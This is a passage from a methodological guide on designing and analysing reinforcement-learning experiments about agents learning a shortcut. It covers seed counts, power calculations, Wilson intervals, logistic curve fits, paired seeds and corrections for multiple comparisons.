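A researcher may train ten agents and report only the best three. Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs in seven earlier papers and found that one reported only its best five runs and another only its best two or three. Suppose a method produces a goal agent 40% of the time. Ten runs then have an 83% chance of including at least three goal agents, so a researcher who selects the best three could usually report perfect success, even though most agents take the shortcut.

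Comparing only the best agent from each method also favours less consistent methods. Suppose two methods have the same average score and normally distributed scores, but the second has twice the standard deviation. The best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above its method's average, so the second method's best agent will beat that average by about twice as much as the first's.

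Testing the selected agent on new episodes can give a fair estimate of its performance, but it can't correct the impression that the method usually produces such agents, because the results of the other runs are still missing.

Excluding runs can also exaggerate the difference between two methods. Suppose one method produces three corner agents in five runs and another produces one. If the researcher finds a reason to drop a goal agent from the first group and the corner agent from the second, the results become three of four and zero of four. The difference grows from 40 to 75 percentage points without any new evidence. Makin and Orban de Xivry call the broader problem circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to analyse and then to test it.

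Reporting only some values of the shortcut strength k can also make identical methods look different. Suppose two identical methods each have a shortcut rate of 0.5 at all six strengths tested, with five runs per method at each strength. At any one strength, the chance that they differ by at least three corner agents is 11%. The chance of seeing this at one or more of the six strengths is 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. A paper that shows only the strength with the largest difference could present a chance result as a large effect.

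Significance tests have the same problem. If a researcher makes six independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 26%. With twenty comparisons it is 64%. Even an honest researcher can be misled, because it is often easy to find a sensible explanation afterwards for an unusual result at one k. The apparent effect will usually shrink in new runs at that strength, because luck helped make the original result stand out.

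Warning signs include missing seed numbers, unexplained differences in the number of runs per cell, and a "representative" agent chosen by unstated rules. A main result at an odd value such as k = 0.97 also gives readers reason to ask which other values the researchers tried. The concern is much smaller if they chose that value in advance or repeated the result with new seeds.

### Significant at one strength but not at another

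Suppose a researcher compares a new training method with the standard one at two shortcut strengths, with ten runs of each method at each strength. An exact test for comparing counts gives these p-values.

| k | Standard method | New method | Reduction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9 of 10 take the shortcut | 3 of 10 | 60 points | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 8 of 10 take the shortcut | 3 of 10 | 50 points | 0.07 |

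The new method's improvement is significant at a shortcut strength of 0.99 but not at 0.95. This doesn't show that the method works only when the shortcut is very strong, because the reductions differ by only 10 percentage points and the standard error of that difference is about 26 points. A single run in the standard group accounts for the difference in significance.

Makin and Orban de Xivry describe concluding that two effects differ because only one is statistically significant as a very common error. In their example, two groups have the same average effect but different spreads, and only the group with the smaller spread has an effect significantly different from zero. To claim that the effects differ, the researchers would need to compare them directly. A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

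The error can also produce a threshold that depends on the number of seeds. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold at the weakest shortcut that agents take significantly more often than a control group in which no agent takes it. With five runs in each group, the difference is significant under the exact test only if at least four agents take the shortcut, or 80%. With ten runs the minimum is five agents, or 50%, and with twenty it is still five, or 25%.

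If the observed rates matched the gradual curve in the six-value example as closely as possible, the threshold would be at k = 0.995 with five runs, 0.99 with ten and 0.98 with twenty, even though the agents' tendency to take the shortcut would be the same in all three experiments. A report that locates a threshold by the first significant result should therefore give the shortcut rates on both sides and compare them directly.

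## Choosing how many strengths and how many seeds to run

The number of runs an experiment needs depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. One clear case is enough to show that a set-up can produce a shortcut agent, so it makes sense to use the strength where the shortcut seems most likely and keep training agents until one takes it. If one run in five takes the shortcut, 14 seeds give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

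To show that reliance rises with k, a researcher needs runs over a wide range of strengths, but only a few at each. Locating a threshold takes many runs at closely spaced strengths around the change. Showing that a remedy works takes many runs with and without it at the same strengths. These should include a strength at which ordinary training often produces shortcut agents, because otherwise the remedy has little to reduce.

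### Power and the two kinds of error

An experiment can miss a real difference, which is called a false negative, as well as find a false one. Its power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, which means accepting a 20% chance of missing such a difference. With a fixed number of runs, a stricter significance level makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common. Adding runs increases power without allowing more false positives.

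Colas and colleagues show how to plan for statistical power by comparing two versions of a training algorithm on HalfCheetah, using a pilot with five seeds each. The version that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions averaged 3,523, with a standard deviation of 1,341. The version that adds noise to the network's weights instead averaged 4,905, with a standard deviation of 990. The difference of 1,382 was not significant (Welch's t-test, p = 0.1).

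The researchers then calculated that if the true difference was 1,382, an experiment with five seeds per version would miss it 51% of the time, and one with ten seeds would miss it 19% of the time. They ran ten seeds per version, and the test gave p = 0.0037.

Those percentages apply to a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would miss the same difference about 68% of the time with five seeds and 31% with ten, and would need about 13 seeds for 80% power. A researcher should use the one-sided figures only if they commit to a direction before seeing any results.

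The calculation also assumes independent runs, roughly bell-shaped scores and a good estimate of their spread. A small pilot can badly underestimate the spread. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a researcher who needs 17 runs per group would plan for only 7 after underestimating the standard deviation by 40%, which can easily happen with a five-run pilot. They recommend running at least 20 seeds in the pilot and more in the main experiment than the formula gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests using about ten seeds in the pilot and planning for the smallest improvement the researcher would care about. That is safer than planning for the difference seen in the pilot, which may be large by luck.

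For two groups with the same standard deviation σ and a true difference of Δ, the number of runs per group for 80% power at the 5% level is about

n = 15.7 × σ² / Δ².

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of runs you need. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to language models trained by reinforcement learning, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per group, detecting a 3-point gain takes 44, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99.

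Shortcut experiments can be much noisier. If half the agents always go to the corner and half never do, the standard deviation is 50 points, ten times as large. Detecting a 5-point difference would then take nearly 1,600 runs per group.

### Telling two shortcut rates apart

When each run counts simply as a shortcut agent or not, the spread follows from the shortcut rate, so the researcher needs only a guess at the two rates. Call them p₁ and p₂, and their average p̄. The usual normal approximation gives

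n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose a researcher expects 40% of agents to take the shortcut at one strength and 80% at another. The average is 0.6, and

n = (1.358 + 0.532)² / 0.4² ≈ 22.3,

so the experiment needs about 23 runs at each value, or 46 in all. The approximation is slightly optimistic for counts this small, and the exact test needs about 28 per value. An error in the guessed rates matters more. If the higher rate is really 70%, even the approximation requires 42.

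| True shortcut rates | Runs per value |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 |
| 40% and 80% | 23 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |

Even a large published experiment can have too few seeds for some comparisons. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in a grid world where visiting certain squares in the right order produces a lasting benefit. With one standard method, 50% of the 50 seeds produced agents that obtained the benefit in most test episodes, and with another, 68% did. Reliably detecting a difference this large between independent groups would take almost 120 seeds per method.

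### Why a trend needs fewer runs per value

A trend test uses all the runs to check whether shortcut agents become more common as k rises. In the invented curve used earlier, the shortcut rates at the six strengths are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%. A test that numbers the strengths from one to six and checks whether the rate rises with the number needs about four runs per strength, or 24 in all, for 80% power. Telling apart the two middle strengths, with rates of 40% and 60%, takes 97 runs at each.

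The trend is easier to detect because the rates at the weakest and strongest shortcuts differ by 80 percentage points and every run counts toward the same comparison. A flatter curve needs more runs, about 17 per strength if the rate rises in equal steps from 30% to 70%.

If the only question is whether strength matters, putting all the runs at the two ends of the strength range requires even fewer runs. For rates of 10% and 90%, the approximation gives five runs at each end. But two strengths can't show whether the change is gradual or whether reliance peaks in between. A trend test can also miss a curve that rises and then falls, and a significant result doesn't show where the rate changes most.

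### What experiments with many seeds have found

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods for training simulated robots to earn rewards while limiting unsafe behaviour. The researchers ran each method on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, then measured how quickly the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added seeds. Its half-width, the distance from the average to either end, was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Adding more seeds narrowed the interval only slightly, and the researchers used ten for their main results.

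With ten seeds, the interval's half-width was about 5% on the easiest tasks but about 30% on the hardest, where agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore poor evidence that the seed doesn't matter.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reached a much higher number by testing how often confidence intervals contain the true value. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 simple environments and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 small samples of each size from these results and calculated bootstrap intervals for the algorithms' overall scores. When every environment had equal weight, the intervals from small samples were too narrow. The researchers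 advise against relying on such intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment.

With another weighting, the intervals were reliable at much smaller sample sizes, but only because they were too wide to tell the algorithms apart. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more seeds if several algorithms performed similarly.

The two answers differ mainly because the two groups studied different questions. Tomilin and colleagues measured how fast an interval narrows, but a narrow interval can still miss the true value. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, and they combined results from environments with very different scores. Their figure of 100 is a reason for caution about bootstrap intervals and close rankings, not a minimum for every experiment. A researcher with simple counts can instead use an exact interval,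 which is valid for any number of runs but may be wide.

The number of seeds needed also depends on the measure. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents with and without memory to pick up a red ball in a small grid world, using 30 seeds for each. About ten seeds per type of agent were enough to detect a 10-point difference when the measure was the final success rate, but about a hundred were needed when it was a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task.

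The verdict depended on whether the agent passed two consecutive checks during training, each with one attempt at each of 32 maps. Luck in those attempts caused 76% of the variation in the verdict between seeds. Luck can also affect a yes-or-no criterion for the shortcut if many agents go to the corner in about half of their test episodes and each agent is tested on only a few episodes.

### Dividing a budget of 60 runs

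Suppose a researcher has enough compute for 60 runs with one training method. The table compares three ways to divide them. The margin is the approximate half-width of a 95% interval when half the agents take the shortcut. The last column gives two rates that the researcher could distinguish with about 80% power.

| Strengths × seeds | Chance of missing a 20% minority at one value | Margin | Rates it can tell apart |
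|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 1% | ±22 points | 28% and 72% |
| 6 × 10 | 11% | ±31 points | 20% and 80% |
| 12 × 5 | 33% | ±44 points | 10% and 90% |

Running three strengths with 20 seeds each works well for comparing a few values chosen in advance, such as the control value, k = 0.99 and k = 1. It is also the best of the three designs for finding a minority of shortcut agents. However, it shows almost nothing about the shape of the curve between those values.

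Six strengths with ten seeds each is a sensible default when the researcher doesn't know at which strength behaviour changes. This design can establish a fairly steep trend and roughly where most of the rise occurs, but it usually can't distinguish neighbouring strengths unless the rate differs greatly between them.

Twelve strengths with five seeds each work best for a sharp threshold. If the rate jumps from almost zero to almost 100%, five runs per strength are enough to show the jump, and the closer spacing locates it more precisely. If the rate changes gradually, the count at any one strength is too noisy to interpret alone, but a smooth curve fitted to all 60 runs can still be informative.

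To test a remedy, the researcher has to divide the same 60 runs between two methods. Three strengths leave ten runs per method at each strength, and six leave only five. Two or three strengths are usually a better choice than six, unless the researcher expects the remedy to work at some strengths and not others.

### Running the sweep in stages

A researcher who doesn't know where the change is can begin with a coarse sweep and spend the remaining runs near it. With 60 runs, the first stage might use 24, with four seeds at each of six strengths. The researcher then finds the neighbouring pair of strengths with the largest rise in shortcut agents and trains 18 more agents at each, using new seeds.

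The new seeds are necessary because chance differences between runs influence which pair the first stage selects. Suppose the true shortcut rate is 50% at all six strengths, with no change to find. In 77% of such sweeps, at least one neighbouring pair will differ by two or more runs out of four, an apparent difference of at least 50 percentage points. The new runs alone give a fair comparison of the chosen pair, because adding the first-stage runs would carry this chance difference into the final estimate.

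Before the first run, the researcher should write down how to choose the pair, how to handle ties, how many seeds to add and what result will count as a threshold. The plan should also cover the case where no pair stands out, for example by spreading the remaining runs evenly over all six values. If the true rates at the chosen pair are 40% and 60%, the difference will usually not be significant with 18 runs at each value, and the researcher should then report that the experiment did not establish a sharp change.

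Fixing the number of runs in advance also prevents the researcher from adding seeds until the result becomes significant. Testing the results after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first p below 0.05 raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

Reveron-Fonseca similarly separated the stages. The first stage measured the noise with 30 seeds, and the second tested explanations with 20 new seeds. The final test used maps that no agent had seen, and the software blocked access to them until the researcher had finalized the analysis. Reveron-Fonseca added one comparison after seeing partial results and labeled it exploratory in the paper.

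### Using the same seeds at every strength

A researcher can use the same seeds, such as 1 to 10, at every value of k or different seeds at each. Sharing seeds can make comparisons more precise if a seed affects the outcome in a similar way at different strengths. For example, some initial weights might favour the corner rule at both k = 0.98 and k = 0.99. Comparing runs that share a seed removes part of that effect.

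Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the scores in the two cells, and let ρ be the correlation between runs with the same seed. With n shared seeds, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n.

With separate seeds, the last term in the brackets disappears. If the two spreads are equal and the correlation is 0.9, sharing seeds reduces the variance to a tenth, the same reduction as from ten times as many independent runs. Sharing seeds has no effect on the variance if the correlation is zero, and increases it if the correlation is negative.

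*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) reports correlations between runs with and without a basic income in a simulated economy where a government learns a tax policy. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations for economic output and wealth inequality ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With one training objective, the estimated effect of a basic income on a standard index of wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few kinds of policy the government learns, and that adding a basic income changes only the details.

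Correlations may not be that high in a shortcut sweep, because agents trained with the same seed but different values of k soon diverge. Pairing runs by seed is most likely to help when the researcher compares neighbouring values of k and uses separate random generators for weights, levels and actions. The researcher can estimate the correlation in a pilot, but only roughly if the pilot uses few seeds.

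Sharma notes that zero correlation gives the same variance as independent runs, but in a small experiment a paired analysis still gives a wider interval. It estimates the spread from fewer independent numbers, so it uses a t-distribution with heavier tails. With five seeds and no correlation, the paired interval is about 20% wider on average.

For yes-or-no outcomes, only seeds whose outcome changes between the two strengths provide evidence of a difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the exact McNemar test, which is based on these changes, with training seeds as the unit. Suppose 20 shared seeds produce 8 corner agents at k = 0.98 and 14 at k = 0.99. If the 8 seeds that produced corner agents at k = 0.98 also did so at k = 0.99, six seeds changed, all towards the corner. The paired test gives p = 0.03, while an exact test that ignores the pairing gives p = 0.11. If nine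 seeds changed towards the corner and three changed away from it, the totals would be the same, but the paired test would give p = 0.15.

Shared seeds improve comparisons between strengths but not the estimate of the shortcut rate at any one strength. An unusual set of seeds could raise or lower the whole curve. Running the same ten seeds at six strengths gives sixty runs but only ten independent draws of whatever runs with the same seed share, and the analysis has to account for this.

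### Tuning without favouring one strength

Training settings such as the learning rate can affect both an agent's skill and its reliance on the shortcut. If a researcher tunes them only at k = 0.50, agents trained at k = 0.99 may learn poorly because the settings don't suit their training levels. The resulting curve would mix the effects of k and the tuning.

Settings can make a large difference to results. Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit on the size of each policy update from 0.3 to 0.1. On one task, this raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had beaten them.

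For most sweeps, the simplest solution is to use the same settings at every strength. The researcher can try each candidate group of settings at the lowest, middle and highest strengths, then choose the one with the best average success on ordinary levels, provided that agents reach the minimum skill at all three. The choice should not depend on results from disambiguating levels. Choosing the settings that produce the fewest corner agents would itself reduce shortcut learning, so the final curve would understate how often ordinary training leads to the shortcut.

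If no one group of settings works at every strength, the researcher can tune each strength separately, using the same number of trials for each. The curve then shows the behavior of well-tuned agents, and part of any change with k may be due to the different settings. Repeating two or three strengths with a second learning rate would show whether the main result depends on the learning rate.

Tuning runs need different seeds from the final comparisons, because the winning settings do well partly by luck on the seeds used to select them. Reveron-Fonseca tried three learning rates for each of two new kinds of agent, using three tuning seeds that were not used in the later comparisons. Reveron-Fonseca fixed the rule for choosing the rate before the tuning runs began.

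### When a run is too expensive to repeat often

The first option is to make the runs faster. Tomilin and colleagues completed a run of 500 million steps on one task in 13 minutes, using software that runs both the simulation and the training on a graphics processor. Researchers can then run the full sweep in a small environment and test only two strengths in the slower one, such as the control value and the strength of most interest. This can show whether the difference between those two points recurs, but it doesn't prove that the curve has the same shape in both environments.

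At least four runs at each strength are worthwhile for a significance test. With three runs at each, even a perfect split, with three corner agents at one strength and none at the other, gives an exact p-value of 0.10. With four, a perfect split gives 0.03.

If only one full run is possible, Jordan and colleagues recommend studying what happens during learning instead of comparing whole runs. The researcher saves the agent partway through training, changes one condition, trains briefly, measures the effect, then returns to the saved copy and tries another. They contrast this with their own tests in a small grid of four rooms, where they could do 100 runs at each of six strengths of an exploration bonus.

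A researcher could train one agent at k = 0.999 until it heads for the corner, then continue training copies of it at k = 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. Comparing the copies would show how many disambiguating levels it takes to change this agent's behaviour. Using several seeds for each continuation would show how much chance matters after the copies are made. But because all the copies share the same early training, they cannot show how often a new agent would adopt the shortcut.

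## Analysing the results across strengths and seeds

Suppose a researcher trains ten agents in the grid world at each of five strengths, with a different seed for each of the 50 runs. Every agent passes the skill test. The researcher then tests each agent on 100 disambiguating episodes and counts it as a shortcut agent if it goes to the corner in more than half of them. The counts are invented and unrelated to the earlier tables.

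| k | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agents | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

### Plotting every run

The first step is to plot each run as a dot, with k on the horizontal axis and the share of episodes in which the agent went to the corner on the vertical axis. Small sideways shifts keep dots with similar scores from hiding each other. If any agents had failed the skill test, their runs would need a different symbol.

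At k = 0.8, the graph might show six dots below 10% and four above 90%. The count of 4 in 10 is then a good summary, because each agent clearly follows one rule. If the ten dots were spread between 20% and 80%, a small change in the criterion could turn a count of four into three or six, so the researcher should analyse the scores rather than the count.

A logarithmic axis of 1 − k cannot show k = 1, so the researcher would have to plot that cell separately at the edge of the graph.

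### An interval for each strength

The usual textbook 95% interval for a rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated from the observed rate. For 0 of 10 runs, this formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, although ten runs can't prove that the shortcut never occurs. For 8 of 10, it gives 55% to 105%.

The formula also does worse than it should when the rate is moderate, and more observations don't steadily improve it. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that when the true rate is 50%, the textbook 95% interval contains it 89.1% of the time for 10 observations, 85.4% for 12, 95.1% for 17 and 91.9% for 40. For 40 or fewer observations, they recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval.

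The Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which the observed rate p̂ is within z standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With n runs, the condition is

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √[p(1 − p)/n].

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

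The 95% Wilson interval for 4 of 10 is (0.592 ± 0.359)/1.384, or 17% to 69%. For 0 of 10, the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/13.84, or 28%.

| k | Observed rate | Wilson interval | Textbook interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0–28% | 0–0% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 2–40% | −9–29% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 17–69% | 10–70% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 49–94% | 55–105% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 72–100% | 100–100% |

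The researcher can conclude that the shortcut is much more common at k = 1.0 than at 0.5, and more common at 0.9 than at 0.7, because the intervals in each pair don't overlap. The data don't establish that agents trained at k = 0.5 never take the shortcut, since they are also compatible with a rate of one in four. At k = 0.9 the interval starts just below 50%, so the claim that most runs take the shortcut there is slightly too strong.

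Two rates may still differ when their intervals overlap. For example, 0 of 10 and 5 of 10 give overlapping intervals of 0–28% and 24–76%, but an exact test of the difference gives p = 0.03. To compare the cells at 0.8 and 0.9, the researcher needs an interval for the difference. The observed difference is 40 percentage points, and a standard method that combines the two Wilson intervals gives an interval of −2 to 67 points, which includes zero. The data therefore don't establish that the rate rises between those two strengths.

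Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reached similar conclusions about intervals by simulating tests of language models. They generated 80,000 data sets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 yes-or-no results each. The textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 results, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For 0 of 10, the Bayesian interval is 0.2% to 28%, almost the same as Wilson's. The exact interval is somewhat wider, at 0% to 31%, because it is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

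The Wilson interval has no such guarantee, and Brown and colleagues note that its coverage drops sharply at some rates very close to 0 or 1. Suppose that 1.7% of runs produce a shortcut agent. If one run in ten produces a shortcut agent, the interval starts at 1.8%, just above the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when none of the ten runs produces one, which happens 84% of the time. For a claim about a very rare shortcut, the exact interval is safer.

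Some researchers analyse every test episode and use clustered standard errors to account for similarity between episodes from the same agent. This is better than treating the episodes as independent, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the resulting confidence intervals are also unreliable for small data sets. With ten agents per strength, it is simpler to combine each agent's episodes into one result.

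### Fitting a curve

The separate intervals ignore the order of the strengths. A logistic curve uses all 50 runs and describes the rise with two numbers. If p is the chance that a run produces a shortcut agent, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(k − k₅₀))).

The midpoint k₅₀ is the strength at which half the runs produce shortcut agents. The slope b determines how steeply the probability p of a shortcut agent rises with the strength k. Each increase of 0.1 in k multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(0.1b).

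The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the two values that make the observed counts most probable. For these data they are k₅₀ = 0.82 and b = 20. Many programs report an intercept (here −16.6) instead of a midpoint. Dividing the intercept by the slope and changing the sign gives the midpoint.

| k | Observed shortcut agents | Expected from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 |
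| 0.8 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 9.7 |

With a slope of 20, the odds of the shortcut rise by a factor of about 7.5 for each 0.1 increase in k. At the midpoint, the rate climbs by about 5 percentage points for each 0.01 increase. The rate goes from 10% at about k = 0.71 to 90% at about k = 0.93. The width of this range, 4.39/b, is easier to understand than b itself.

The evidence for a rise with k is very strong. If k made no difference, the chance of a trend at least this steep would be less than one in a million. The results only weakly support the logistic shape, because many other S-shaped curves would fit five cells of ten runs about as well.

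This curve also assumes that the shortcut rate approaches 100% when k is high enough. That may be wrong, because some agents may learn the intended behaviour even at k = 1. If the rate levelled off at 70%, for example, the estimates of the midpoint and slope would be wrong. The researcher could add a third parameter for the maximum rate, but would need several cells on the level part of the curve to estimate it.

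### An interval for the midpoint

The researcher can use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the midpoint. At each strength, a program draws ten runs at random from the ten observed, putting each one back before the next draw, so some runs can appear several times and others not at all. The program fits the curve to the new set of 50 runs, records the midpoint, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the midpoints form a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 0.78 to 0.86.

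*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the same procedure, called a stratified bootstrap, for results on multiple tasks. The program draws runs separately within each task. In both cases, it must draw whole runs, not individual test episodes.

The slope is much less certain. In about 4% of the redrawn data sets, no run takes the shortcut at k = 0.7 and every run takes it at k = 0.9, so the best-fitting curve is a vertical step with infinite slope. Because this share exceeds 2.5%, the 95% interval for the slope has no upper limit. Its lower limit is about 13. The rate might therefore jump at one strength, or rise from 10% to 90% over a range of k about 0.34 wide. The experiment shows roughly where behaviour changes but not whether there is a threshold.

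The bootstrap also assigns no uncertainty to the two end cells. All ten runs at k = 0.5 have the same outcome, so every resample of them does too, although the true rate there could be as high as 28%. One alternative is to simulate new counts from the fitted curve, which occasionally produces a goal agent at k = 1.0. If this gives a clearly different interval for the midpoint, there is too little data for either interval to be reliable.

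### When the curve goes down

A logistic curve either rises or falls throughout. Suppose the counts at 0.8 and 0.9 were swapped, so the five cells had 0, 1, 8, 4 and 10 shortcut agents. The program would still report a midpoint of 0.82, because the total would still be 23 and the shortcut agents would be only slightly less concentrated at high k. But the observed rate would cross 50% three times, and the midpoint would not describe any of the crossings well.

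Comparing the observed and expected counts would reveal the problem. The new curve would predict about 4.5 shortcut agents at k = 0.8 and 7.4 at k = 0.9, but the data contain 8 and 4. A test of the fit over all five cells would give p ≈ 0.006, though this is only approximate with such small counts.

The drop from 8 of 10 agents at strength 0.8 to 4 of 10 at 0.9 could be chance, since an exact test of that difference alone gives p = 0.17. If there is good reason to think that strengthening the shortcut can't make it less common among trained agents, the best estimate pools the two strengths, giving 12 of 20, or 60%, at both. Otherwise, the researcher should report the rate and interval at each strength, give no midpoint, and train more agents at 0.8 and 0.9 with new seeds.

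The drop could also be real, for example if agents became less skilled at high k. Counting the unskilled runs in each cell would reveal this.

### When cells share seeds

If the researcher uses seeds 1 to 10 at every strength, runs with the same seed may have similar outcomes. The bootstrap should then draw ten seed numbers with replacement and take all five runs for each. Drawing separately at each strength would ignore the similarity between runs that share a seed.

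In the invented data, the similarity would be greatest if each seed had its own switching point. One seed would produce shortcut agents from k = 0.7 upwards, three more from 0.8, four more from 0.9, and the last two only at 1.0. The counts would be the same as before, but the interval for the midpoint would be nearly 30% wider because the data would contain ten independent switching points instead of 50 independent runs.

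*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* found only weak correlation between runs that shared a seed in the data it examined, unlike in the simulated economies in Sharma's study. Drawing whole seeds is appropriate in both cases. If runs with the same seed are unrelated, the interval will be about the same as if the runs were drawn separately.

### Testing a remedy at several strengths

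Suppose the researcher now tests a remedy, such as a different training method, with ten new runs at each of the five strengths. These counts are also invented. The last column gives the p-value from a separate exact test at each strength.

| k | Standard training | Remedy | Reduction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 points | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 points | 1 |
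| 0.8 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 30 points | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40 points | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 points | 1 |

None of the five tests is significant on its own, but the remedy did better at four strengths and worse at none. A stratified exact test, which compares the methods within each strength and then combines the evidence, gives p = 0.013. This is good evidence that the remedy reduces shortcut learning somewhere in this range, which a researcher who looked only at the five separate tests could miss.

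A separate curve fitted to the remedy's results has its midpoint at 0.91, compared with 0.82 for standard training. The difference is 0.09, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.15. With the remedy, the shortcut must therefore be stronger before half of the agents adopt it.

The next question is whether the remedy works better at some strengths than at others. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction between the remedy and k. The researcher can estimate it by fitting both sets of results together:

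log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b(k − 0.85) + cR + dR(k − 0.85),

where R is 0 for standard training and 1 for the remedy. The number c is the remedy's effect on the logarithm of the odds at k = 0.85, a strength in the middle of the rise. The number d measures how this effect changes as k increases, so it is the interaction. If d is zero, the remedy multiplies the odds of the shortcut by the same amount at every strength.

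For the invented data, c is about −2.0 and d is about 3, with an approximate 95% interval for d from −15 to 21. The data show no sign of an interaction, but they can't rule out a large one. Between k = 0.85 and 1.0, a d of 15 would change the remedy's effect by 2.25, which is enough to cancel it, so the researcher shouldn't report that the remedy works equally well at all strengths.

A researcher who assumes no interaction would estimate that the remedy cuts the odds to about a seventh at every strength, with an approximate interval from 0.03 to 0.6 times the original odds. The same cut in the odds produces different reductions in percentage points. A shortcut rate of 40% would fall to about 8%, one of 80% to about 35%, and one of 98% only to about 87%. A constant effect on the odds would therefore produce the pattern in the table, where the largest reductions are in the middle. A researcher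 who measured the effect in percentage points would find an interaction in the same results. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data. Someone deciding whether to use the remedy will usually care about percentage points at a realistic k.

The effect may also change too abruptly for a model with one number d. For example, some of the regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested have no disambiguating levels to find at k = 1, so their benefit would disappear there even if it had been growing until then. The researcher can fit the model to the strengths below 1 and analyse k = 1 separately. In the invented data, the reduction at k = 1.0 is 10 points with an interval from −19 to 40, so the remedy might have no effect there or even do slight harm.

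### Making several comparisons

Whether the tests need a correction for the extra false positives that come with many comparisons depends on the claim. If the researcher claims that the remedy works for *at least one* of five strengths, and accepts any significant result as proof, the tests need a correction. If the claim is that the remedy works for *every one* of the five, all five tests have to be significant. No correction is needed in that case, because a remedy that fails at any strength has at most a 5% chance of passing the test there. This second claim can't be supported if standard training produces no shortcut agents at one of the strengths.

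The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests and a significance level of 0.05, a p-value has to be below 0.01 to count as significant. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but detects more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large.

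Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.60. Without a correction, four are significant. Bonferroni's method accepts only the first. Holm's method also accepts the second, because 0.011 is below 0.0125, but stops at the third, because 0.02 is above 0.0167. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts the first four, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results rather than the chance of having any. That may be good enough for choosing which strengths to study next, but it is too lenient for a claim about each strength individually.

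The same issue affects the intervals, because five independent 95% intervals have only about a 77% chance of all containing their true rates. Using 99% intervals, with z = 2.58 in the Wilson formula, raises that chance to about 95%. The interval for 4 of 10 then widens from 17–69% to 13–75%, and the interval for 0 of 10 from 0–28% to 0–40%.

A single main comparison doesn't need correction if the researcher chose it in advance. The stratified test and the shift in the midpoint are both good choices because each uses all the strengths at once. The researcher should name one of them as the main result before training begins and treat the separate tests as descriptive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* urges caution about significance tests in general and favours intervals, which also give the size of an effect. In this example, the interval for the shift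 in the midpoint is more informative than p = 0.013.

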